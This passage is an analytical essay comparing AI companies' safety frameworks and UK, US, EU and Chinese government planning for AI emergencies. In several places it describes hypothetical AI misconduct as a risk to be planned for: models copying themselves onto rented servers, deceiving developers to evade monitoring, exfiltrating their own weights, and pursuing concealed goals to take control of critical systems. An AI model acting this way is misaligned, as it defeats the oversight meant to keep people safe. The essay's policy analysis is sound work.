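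ASL-2 covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities. Anthropic put Claude 2 at this level and thought other leading models of the time probably belonged there too. Such a model might give information about biological weapons that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to be of practical use. Anthropic promised to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from opportunistic thieves, to train the model to refuse harmful requests, and to give users a way to report dangerous answers.

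ASL-3 covers models that substantially increase the risk that somebody will deliberately cause a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or that show early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic would make it unlikely that criminals or terrorists could steal it, and expensive even for governments to do so. The company would release the model only if leading experts spent at least many dozens of hours on each subject trying to extract dangerous help and failed.

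Anthropic speculated that ASL-4 would include models that had become the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks, and models that could survive and copy themselves in the real world unless people made a focused effort to stop them. The company promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and ASL-5 before it trained an ASL-4 model.

Anthropic gave five sample tasks for judging whether a model could operate on its own. In one, the model had to write a program that would spread to poorly protected computers on a test network. Each task would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. This was a cautious rule. A model with only a 10 per cent chance of success on each independent try would pass a task with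 a probability of:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The company chose the rule because it expected that developers could easily improve a model that succeeded one time in ten.

Testing also had to happen early enough. Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. It designed the tests to trigger before the danger point, with a gap equivalent to a sixfold increase. Suppose the tests trigger at 100 units of effective compute and the danger begins at 600. A model that passes at 99 units faces its next test at 396, and fails before reaching the danger point. But if the danger begins at 300, the model reaches that point before the company tests it again.

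The method therefore depends on knowing the size of the gap. An October 2024 review, included in Anthropic's published history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), found that staff had not explicitly designed the tests in one subject to establish the sixfold margin. It also found that existing techniques could not predict such margins with confidence, and that the company had relied on observation and rough estimates.

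If a model triggered a test before the next level's security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it found the test had been too cautious, it could write a new one and continue. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, staff would lock down access to the weights, and senior executives would consider deleting them.

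### Where the analogy breaks

The comparison with biosafety levels works best for the basic idea of graded measures. Having set levels means a company does not have to devise new precautions for every model, just as a laboratory does not have to for every organism. Anthropic noted that "ASL-3", like a biosafety level, was mainly the name of a set of measures, though people would naturally speak of "an ASL-3 model". By October 2024 its policy listed capability thresholds separately from the safeguards they required, much as biologists separate risk groups from biosafety levels.

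The main difference is what people know at the start. A scientist who orders a sample of the Marburg virus knows how dangerous it is and books a level 4 laboratory before it arrives. An AI developer trains a model first and then tests what it can do, so a dangerous model may already be stored on the company's computers by the time it is tested.

Biologists have a rule for unfamiliar organisms. According to Florida State University's page, staff should handle an organism closely related to a level 4 agent at level 4 until they have enough data to justify a lower level. Anthropic did the reverse, keeping each new model at the current level until test results justified moving it up, with the sixfold margin as protection. To follow the biologists' rule, Anthropic would have had to hold every much larger model under the strictest precautions until tests had cleared it. It could hardly have promised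 this in 2023, since it did not yet know what the strictest precautions were.

Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem. It wrote that the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist today, whereas the higher ASLs covered systems that nobody had built. It compared the task to "building the airplane while flying it". It also thought there would probably be levels beyond ASL-4, although the biosafety scale has a highest level.

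Anthropic's safety levels differ from the biosafety levels in two other ways that get less attention. The biosafety levels mainly protect laboratory workers and their neighbours from accidents, and the manual covers theft and deliberate misuse in a separate chapter on biosecurity. Anthropic's "containment" measures for ASL-3 were mostly protections against theft, so they resemble that chapter more than the levels. The biosafety levels are also for organisms that nobody intends to release. Anthropic planned to sell access to its models, so it needed a second set of measures for deployment, which has no equivalent in the biosafety levels.

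Biosafety levels are a form of prevention rather than emergency preparedness in Lakoff and Anderson's sense, because they keep a known hazard inside a laboratory. They offer a city little help in deciding what to do when the Marburg virus escapes. Anthropic's best-documented borrowing is therefore from a field related to emergency planning.

Some parts of Anthropic's policy read like an emergency plan. The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to test its procedures for stopping training and restricting access to a model. It also reserved a right to loosen the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, but only after consulting governments. One example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The American reformers whom Collier and Lakoff studied had tried to build emergency government without this kind of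 exception.

### OpenAI's tripwires, scorecard and drills

The language of emergency planning is much more noticeable in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). OpenAI described the risks it tracked as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine. It promised to search for "unknown unknowns", forecast dangers early enough to prepare for them, hold safety drills and keep a fast track for emergencies. Its example of the worst biological threats was a new "CDC Class A" agent. The CDC's own term is Category A, from a list it drew up around 2000 while planning for bioterrorism. The list includes smallpox and anthrax, and one reason for listing an agent was that health authorities would need to make special preparations for it.

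OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's autonomy. It rated each one Low, Medium, High or Critical. The table shows the scale for two of them, with the consequences of each rating.

| Level | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Autonomy | What OpenAI could do if the rating still applied after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
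| Low | Gives information about as useful as textbooks and search engines | Takes single actions on explicit instruction | Release the model |
| Medium | Helps experts create a known threat | Links actions together and acquires resources, such as rented servers | Release the model |
| High | Helps an expert develop a new threat, or helps someone with basic training create one | Does open-ended machine-learning work that is a significant step towards self-improvement | Continue developing the model but not release it |
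| Critical | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone create a known one, or produces one without human help | Survives and copies itself, escapes the company's security or does AI research alone | Stop developing it, except to make it safer |

OpenAI's scorecard would give every model two ratings for each risk, one before safeguards and one after. For the first, testers would use versions of the model without protections, including some they had trained specifically for misuse. This rating would determine how well OpenAI had to protect the model from theft, since a thief could remove the safeguards. The second would determine whether the company could release the model. OpenAI promised to repeat the tests as often as necessary, including whenever effective compute more than doubled.

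The sample scorecard describes a hypothetical model and leaves the results blank. In one proposed test, people with biology doctorates would write instructions for producing a dangerous agent. Some would use only a search engine and others would also use an OpenAI model, so the difference between the groups would measure what the model added. The test would let a company measure an otherwise vague risk, but only to the extent that writing good instructions resembles making a weapon.

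The Preparedness team ran the tests, kept the scorecard and sent a monthly report to a new Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company. OpenAI's leaders appointed the group and its chair. The group recommended what to do, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI stated that the group could not "filibuster", so the company's leaders could act without it. In this respect the group resembles the small coordinating office that American reformers built for emergencies.

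OpenAI also included two example scenarios. In one, the Preparedness team finds a better way to prompt a model and forecasts that the next model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. The team asks for the fast track, the advisory group accepts the evidence and the chief executive approves its plan. The board does not object, and an outside auditor confirms that the safeguards work. The other scenario, about a model that reaches High in persuasion, goes just as smoothly. Nobody in either scenario disputes the evidence or mentions a competitor's release date, and nothing goes wrong outside the company. Exposing disagreement is a large part of a scenario's purpose, and the players in Dark Winter spent much of their time finding out who disagreed with whom.

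The drills might have filled this gap. OpenAI wanted at least one a year, to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies and to test how the organisation would respond under pressure from its own business and culture. The second reason was unusually frank. Laboratory tests can't show whether executives would delay a profitable product that proved dangerous.

### From four levels to two

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* kept only the High and Critical levels because, OpenAI explained, it had not been using the two lower ones in practice. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical when it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. High capability requires strong security during development and effective safeguards before release. Critical capability also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI promised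 to halt development at that level until it had specified them.

In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it helps an expert create a new threat as dangerous as a Category A agent, or if it can carry out the whole process using laboratory equipment without human help.

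The new version tracked three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research and dropped persuasion. To qualify for tracking, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is similar to Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe.

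OpenAI replaced the scorecard with written reports. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Capabilities Report assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report describes the protections and the evidence that they work. OpenAI also called its earlier practice of repeating the capability tests on the protected model "flawed". A refusal during a test is weak evidence of safety if a determined user can get an answer by rewording the request, so assessors now had to examine each safeguard separately.

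Under another new clause, OpenAI might relax its safeguards if another developer released a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. It would first have to confirm the facts and conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic had taken a stricter position in 2023, when it excluded other companies' language models from the baseline it used to measure risk. It argued that otherwise each company could use the others' dangerous models to excuse its own.

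In a short change log entry, OpenAI also said it would "deprioritize" safety drills in favour of continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack a system's safeguards to find weaknesses. The two are poor substitutes for each other, because red-teaming can reveal that a filter fails, while a drill can reveal that nobody can reach the person with authority to withdraw the model. OpenAI kept the fast track for emergencies.

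Google DeepMind uses a single kind of threshold, the Critical Capability Level, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The September 2025 version of its framework sets these levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. The company runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches a level. It recommends a degree of security against theft for each level, and before release it reviews a written case that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

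Both other companies have kept rewriting their policies. Anthropic replaced its framework with a new version in February 2026. By August, OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework as its models reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### How much came from emergency planning

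The developers acknowledge what they took from one another. Anthropic thanked the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a non-profit testing group now called METR, whose idea of a responsible scaling policy it was following. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* reports that ARC Evals helped write Anthropic's policy and that OpenAI's 2023 framework is similar in structure to the group's outline. OpenAI acknowledged the earlier policies in 2023. In 2025 it said that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for choosing risks and that its own new reports paralleled Anthropic's.

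Apart from Anthropic's reference to biosafety, the founding documents contain no comparable acknowledgement of emergency planning. The closest is in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which lists contributing to "pandemic preparedness" among the measures for a model with Critical biological capability. OpenAI meant that it should help this field, and did not claim to have taken its method from it.

The vocabulary, especially "preparedness" and "safety drills", suggests a link to emergency preparedness, but a company could have picked up most of these terms elsewhere. Engineers and soldiers talked about unknown unknowns long before Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, made the phrase famous in 2002. Red-teaming began in Cold War military exercises, but AI developers could have taken it from computer security, where it was already routine. The reference to the CDC's list is better evidence, because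 it is specific and the list comes from planning for biological attack. It shows that OpenAI borrowed a standard for judging danger, but not that it borrowed a way of planning.

The careers of the people involved provide very little evidence of a link between emergency preparedness and AI safety frameworks. OpenAI chose Aleksander Madry, a professor of machine learning, to lead its Preparedness team. In a statement for the US Senate, Madry emphasised evaluations, forecasting and the scientific study of catastrophic risk. Anthropic consulted biosecurity experts about its tests, which is different from hiring people who have run an emergency service. Its security measures drew on work at RAND, where Kahn had written his scenarios, but this work was about protecting model weights from theft. Among the people named in Anthropic's policy, the closest link between the fields is Sella Nevo, one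 of the RAND researchers, who had previously led Google's flood forecasting project.

The structural resemblance is stronger, but nobody has documented where it came from. To design its misuse tests, Anthropic planned to describe who might attack and how, work out which model abilities would make the attack more likely, and write tests for those abilities. The US Department of Homeland Security had followed much the same steps to get from its 15 scenarios to its list of capabilities.

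AI developers use the word "capability" differently, though. The federal planners used it for what hospitals, police forces and city governments should be able to do in a disaster, whereas the developers use it for what a model might be able to do to cause one. A city that scores high on the federal list is well prepared, but a high score in an AI developer's tests means the model is dangerous. Those tests don't measure whether anyone could cope with the result.

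OpenAI's 2023 framework had all three parts of Lakoff's kit: a list of duties, an enactment (drills and example scenarios), and a self-assessment (the scorecard). The 2025 version has more detailed duties and assessments, but it has no example scenarios and gives drills a lower priority. It still relies on threat models, which describe how a harm could happen but do not require anyone to act out a response. The revision therefore reduced the role of enactment, which had been the most distinctive part of the older practice.

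The similarity between several companies' frameworks is weak evidence that they inherited the style from emergency preparedness, since the companies were copying one another. AI developers probably adopted a style of planning that was already widespread by 2023, with one explicit borrowing from laboratory safety. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that they studied civil defence or pandemic planning and applied its methods.

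### Incident plans and rehearsals

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a few provisions for responding to problems after release. For ASL-3 models, the company would keep records of use for at least 30 days to help in an emergency. It would also fix dangerous weaknesses quickly, for example within half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. If attackers needed ten days to exploit a weakness, the company would have five to repair it. This is a sensible way to set a deadline, but staff would have to estimate how long attackers needed during the emergency itself.

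OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, outlines a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The framework sets a much lower threshold for a severe risk than the Preparedness Framework does. Severe risks include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

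The plan begins when the company learns of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or a journalist. Staff decide whether it qualifies, judge its severity and notify the appropriate teams. Response teams then look for the cause, contain the damage and work on a lasting fix. Afterwards the company may review what it has learned, and it reports the incident to the authorities if the law requires it.

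These steps are standard in computer security, which is a more likely source than civil defence, and OpenAI keeps a separate response plan for cybersecurity incidents. The published outline gives the order of the steps, but not the severity levels or the time allowed for each step. It deals mainly with what happens inside the company, which suits incidents such as a leaked model or a faulty safeguard. If an attack cut off a city's water, OpenAI could investigate its model, but others would have to restore the supply.

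*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophe. They thought the most likely one was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Their planning apparently focused on the possibility of public revolt afterward.

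According to Curi, the planning includes testing worst cases but concentrates on educating members of Congress. Executives expected the public to be angry and Democrats to try to shut AI down, and they wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after the event. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major incident within six to twelve months. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" to discuss a range of scenarios, but said it did not regard these as inevitable. The company therefore still held exercises after giving drills a lower priority in 2025. But in August 2026 it dissolved the team that was supposed to manage the drills and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automated summary of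 press reports.

Public reaction is a legitimate subject for an exercise, because a government that loses public trust will find it harder to distribute vaccines. Dark Winter, for example, included mock press conferences. Explaining AI to legislators before a crisis also makes sense, since they may have to write laws in a hurry. However, the companies have a commercial interest in what those laws contain. At least in Curi's account, the rehearsals deal as much with the political consequences of a catastrophe as with containing it.

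## How governments plan for AI emergencies

Governments have mostly planned for AI emergencies by adding AI to existing arrangements. The UK added it to its national risk assessment, and the United States added it to cyber defence and the work of state agencies. The European Union covered it in a law modelled on product safety rules, and China included it in an emergency system that also deals with earthquakes and epidemics. These choices largely determine which body hears about an incident first and what it can do in response.

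*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful test case in which an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud servers. Somebody has to notice, one agency has to take charge, and that agency needs the legal power to make the cloud company shut the servers down. Officials don't need to know how likely the event is to check whether their country could respond this way.

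### The British risk register

The UK government assesses the country's most serious risks in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The public version, the *National Risk Register 2026* (UK Government, 2026), was published on 14 July and covers 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios. A "lead government department" is responsible for each risk and writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for it. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The department scores the scenario's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and expert panels review the result.

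Likelihood is the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. A chance below 0.2 per cent scores 1, and scores of 2 to 5 start at 0.2, 1, 5 and 25 per cent. The top band starts as low as 25 per cent because every risk in the assessment is fairly unlikely, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. The impact score reflects the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy.

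A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, for example, scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which means a chance of 5 to 25 per cent in five years. If the risk is the same every year, the annual chance lies between:

1 − 0.95^(1/5) ≈ 1.0 per cent and 1 − 0.75^(1/5) ≈ 5.6 per cent

The different periods make the scores harder to compare than they look. A likelihood score of 3 means an annual chance of about 0.2 to 1 per cent for a flood, but 0.5 to 2.5 per cent for a terrorist attack. Officials assessing the escaped model would first have to decide whether it was an accident or a malicious act.

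Mengesha and colleagues report that the assessment also leaves out any risk with an estimated chance of less than 1 in 100,000 a year. For malicious acts, the lowest band therefore runs from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000 a year, so risks whose likelihoods differ by up to a hundredfold can get the same score. Some forecasts put the chance of an AI catastrophe well above the cutoff, but a department that did not believe them could leave the event out altogether.

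The British method thus combines two ways of thinking that Lakoff treated as separate. Officials imagine an event, as preparedness planners do, and then estimate its probability, as insurers do, even when they have no past cases to base the estimate on.

The Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method the government used in 2019 to assess risks. The academy's *Building resilience* recommends basing decisions mainly on impact and preparedness, with less attention to likelihood, and considering several scenarios for each risk. The need for several scenarios became obvious during Covid-19, because officials had based their worst-case pandemic on influenza. They now plan for five routes of transmission. The government adopted many of the academy's recommendations but kept the likelihood score. It is reviewing the method again, partly to consider multiple scenarios,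 and will apply the results from 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

### Why British officials call AI a chronic risk

The register covers acute risks, which the guide describes as discrete, time-bound events that need a sudden emergency response. AI is on a separate list of chronic risks, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. These are continuous challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life.

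The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks. It treats them separately because they are systemic and long-lasting, which makes the usual probabilistic assessment less effective. Officials instead gathered evidence, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another. The chapter on AI discusses biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. Most of these problems are gradual, so "chronic" describes them well.

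The government has considered the link between AI and sudden emergencies. Departments must show how chronic risks cause or worsen the acute risks they are responsible for. The analysis connects AI to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and the guide notes that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. If criminals used AI to cause a regional blackout, officials could use their existing plan for a power failure.

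The escaped model fits less well because it would be a discrete event needing a sudden response, which is the government's definition of an acute risk. Existing plans for its possible consequences would not cover how to find and stop it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) keeps its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on a website that republishes parliamentary records. So officials have considered such events, but not in the register that local planners and businesses use.

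### What the UK tests, and against what

The register lists what might happen, and the National Capabilities Assessment examines whether the government could cope. In 2026 it compared 23 response capabilities with what the reasonable worst-case scenarios would require. For the first time, a dedicated team also challenged the findings, with support from the Government Office for Science. A parallel assessment of local emergency planners covered capabilities such as evacuation and shelter, and dealing with telecoms failures, fuel shortages and excess deaths.

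This is close to the American capabilities list of 2005, and what it covers likewise depends on the scenarios behind it. The assessment is internal, and the Cabinet Office reports only that the government is addressing "systemic findings". Because AI is not an acute risk with its own worst-case scenario, the assessment probably tested the response to many things an AI attack might cause, such as a loss of water or power, but not whether anyone could contain the AI system itself.

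Even the plans for familiar emergencies have critics. In November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* found the UK underprepared and its plans largely out of date because they deal with one crisis at a time. A power failure, a water shortage and a cyberattack may happen together or cause one another. This matters particularly for AI because a single capable system could attack several services at once.

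The government's most detailed thinking about AI is in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which it published in June. The report describes five possible worlds in 2030. Officials built the first version in 2023 from five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations

After the incoherent scenarios were removed, 13 remained, and experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. The 2026 version contains rewritten scenarios and covers six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation.

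In the "Slow Burn" scenario, AI progress slows and security measures contain most harms. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms human experts at almost every cognitive task from 2029. The race between the United States and China takes priority over safety, and AI systems with concealed goals gain significant control over critical systems. The other three scenarios fall between these.

The report gives no likelihoods, on the grounds that the uncertainty is too deep for probabilities to resolve. It also assumes that the UK government does nothing new, so that a department can introduce its own policy into each scenario and see whether it still works. An energy official might find that a plan for data centres makes sense in "Slow Burn" but leaves the grid exposed in "Take-Off".

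These scenarios differ from the ones emergency planners usually write. Players in Dark Winter had to ration vaccine, whereas "Take-Off" describes the world after years of change and doesn't require anyone to make an urgent decision. A department would have to write its own incident, which the report encourages. The two official accounts are also in some tension. The scenario report warns that AI could cause serious and potentially existential harm without government intervention, while the risk register treats AI as a gradual pressure that makes other emergencies worse.

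### The British measures of October 2026

On 12 October 2026 the UK Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. AI agents are systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The Cabinet Office warned that a major incident involving them could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle.

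The government would also look at how companies could identify and report near misses. It would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including systems that evade human oversight. Two defensive pilot projects using advanced AI had already helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, and the government would extend both projects.

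Most of the rest of the announcement was a promise to study the problem. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control, but officials gained no new power to stop them. Developers also had no new duty to report an escaped model, though they could warn DSIT or the AI Security Institute voluntarily. Operators of essential services, such as power companies, already have to tell their regulators about serious disruption within 72 hours, but the model would have done its damage by then.

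In an AI emergency, the lead department would run the UK government's response, and COBR, the government's crisis committee, would coordinate departments. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, existing law is inadequate and the need is urgent. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including requisitioning property or banning an activity. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

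Ministers could probably use this power to order a British data centre to switch off its servers, but that would do little if the model were running in another country, such as the United States. The power is also a last resort. The government did not use it even during Covid-19, relying instead on public health law and a new Act. The UK therefore has broad powers once an emergency is declared, but few legal powers to act in the hours before.

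### State laws in the United States

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that handles wildfires and earthquakes. These reports, normally due every three months, summarize any catastrophic risks from using the developers' models inside the company. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses similar figures.

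A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which may be the police or another public safety agency. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, see the 24-hour rule as a way for the state to respond quickly. A quick response depends on the developer choosing the right agency and on that agency knowing how to act on the report.

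The definition of an incident is narrower than it sounds. It covers four situations:

- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

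Only the last situation can produce a warning before anyone has been hurt. The developer might have to report the escape if the model had tricked its monitors, but might not have to if the model had only used a badly protected password and nobody was injured. The quarterly summaries may fill part of this gap, though they describe risks in general and arrive too slowly for an emergency.

The office must review each report it receives and can pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. From 2027, the office must also publish an anonymised annual summary. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks the law. SB 53 does not allow the office to order a developer to withdraw a model or a cloud company to shut one down.

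The governor has much stronger powers under California's general emergency law. The governor can proclaim a state of emergency for listed causes that include cyberterrorism, and can then suspend some state rules and commandeer private property. Sending reports to the emergency office therefore has a practical advantage, because the office already works with the governor. But the governor needs evidence of a disaster or extreme peril before proclaiming an emergency, and the law gives the office little help in recognising one early.

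New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The act requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office can assess developers and publish annual reports, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

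New York's deadline is much shorter than California's ordinary one, but New York's financial regulator has no teams to send to a disaster. Its experience is in supervising companies, including their cybersecurity, so it may be better at spotting a poor safety framework than at managing an emergency. A December 2025 federal executive order challenged state AI laws, but Zhang and colleagues note that the federal government generally needs an act of Congress to override state laws.

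### The federal government

The US federal government plans for AI incidents mainly as a cybersecurity problem. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House recommended adding AI to the standards, procedures and equipment of incident response teams. It told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, to revise its response playbooks to cover AI systems. Federal security chiefs would have to consult their agencies' AI officers during an incident. The plan also called for a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI threats.

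This is sensible for an attack on a government network, where CISA already has staff and procedures. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to disconnect a vulnerable system. It can advise and help private companies, but it has no general power to make a developer switch off a model. The Action Plan is a list of policy recommendations and creates no duties for developers.

In June 2026, President Trump added an earlier form of warning with Executive Order 14409. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works. National security agencies create a classified test of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model has crossed the threshold to be a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access to the model for up to 30 days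 before its first release to "trusted partners", which include operators of critical infrastructure.

The order gives the government its own threshold, whereas companies set the thresholds in their own frameworks. It is also closer to preparedness than to precaution, because the model can still be released, but the agencies and some of the companies it might be used to attack can look for weaknesses first.

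The arrangement has three limits. Participation is voluntary, so the NSA can ask for a model, but the order does not let it block the release. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify for being able to help somebody make a biological weapon. The NSA also sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists points out that this leaves nobody outside the agency able to catch its mistakes, and has proposed using independent research centres as assessors.

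In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report large training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Presidents still have the Act and other emergency powers, but these powers are not specific to AI, and no president has used them to shut down a commercial AI model.

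### Reporting to Brussels

The European Union's AI Act resembles the rules for medical devices more than it resembles civil defence. Companies assess a product, monitor it after release and tell a regulator when it causes serious harm. General-purpose models have their own chapter, with stricter duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk.

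Developers of these models must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act does not turn "undue delay" into a number of days. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
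- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The Code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they are meeting their legal duties, while others must show this some other way. Reporting an incident does not count as admitting fault. Signatories must also estimate when their models will exceed the highest risk tier already reached. Zhang and colleagues argue that these estimates would let authorities plan a response in advance.

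The Code deals more directly with the escaped model than the other rules described here. Five days is still a long time if the model is copying itself, but the developer does not have to wait until somebody is hurt.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk AI systems will now begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Those duties depend on how people use a system, for example in hiring or in running a power grid. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which depend on the model itself, since 2 August 2026.

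The AI Office can demand documents and test a model. If it finds a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other body in this comparison has such explicit powers over a general-purpose model.

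These are regulatory powers, though, and the procedure for using them includes requests, evaluations and possibly a dialogue with the company. Withdrawing a product from sale also does not stop copies already running on other people's servers. The EU's Emergency Response Coordination Centre sends help across borders after floods and earthquakes, but the Act does not direct incident reports to it. If a power grid failed, national governments would manage the emergency and would need the AI Office to share what it knew.

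### China's four phases

China has gone furthest in placing AI within general emergency planning. In February 2025, its new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas needing monitoring and prevention. In April, President Xi Jinping called for "early risk warning and emergency response" systems for AI.

The plan belongs to a system that China has built since the early 2000s. Its central statute, the Emergency Response Law, divides the work into four phases:

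1. In prevention and preparedness, authorities write plans, train rescue teams, store supplies and look for hazards.
2. In monitoring and early warning, they collect reports and issue alerts, which rise from blue through yellow and orange to red.
3. In response and rescue, they evacuate people, seal off dangerous areas, restrict activities and requisition equipment.
4. In recovery and reconstruction, they restore services, assess the losses and investigate what went wrong.

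TC260, a technical committee on cybersecurity standards, has adapted this sequence for companies that provide generative AI. Its guidelines, issued in September 2025, sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks and secret tampering with a model. Under the guidelines, companies should prepare a plan, use automated tools to monitor model inputs and outputs, act quickly when an incident occurs, and review their response afterwards. The guidelines are much closer to an ordinary emergency plan than most Western frameworks are, although they are not binding.

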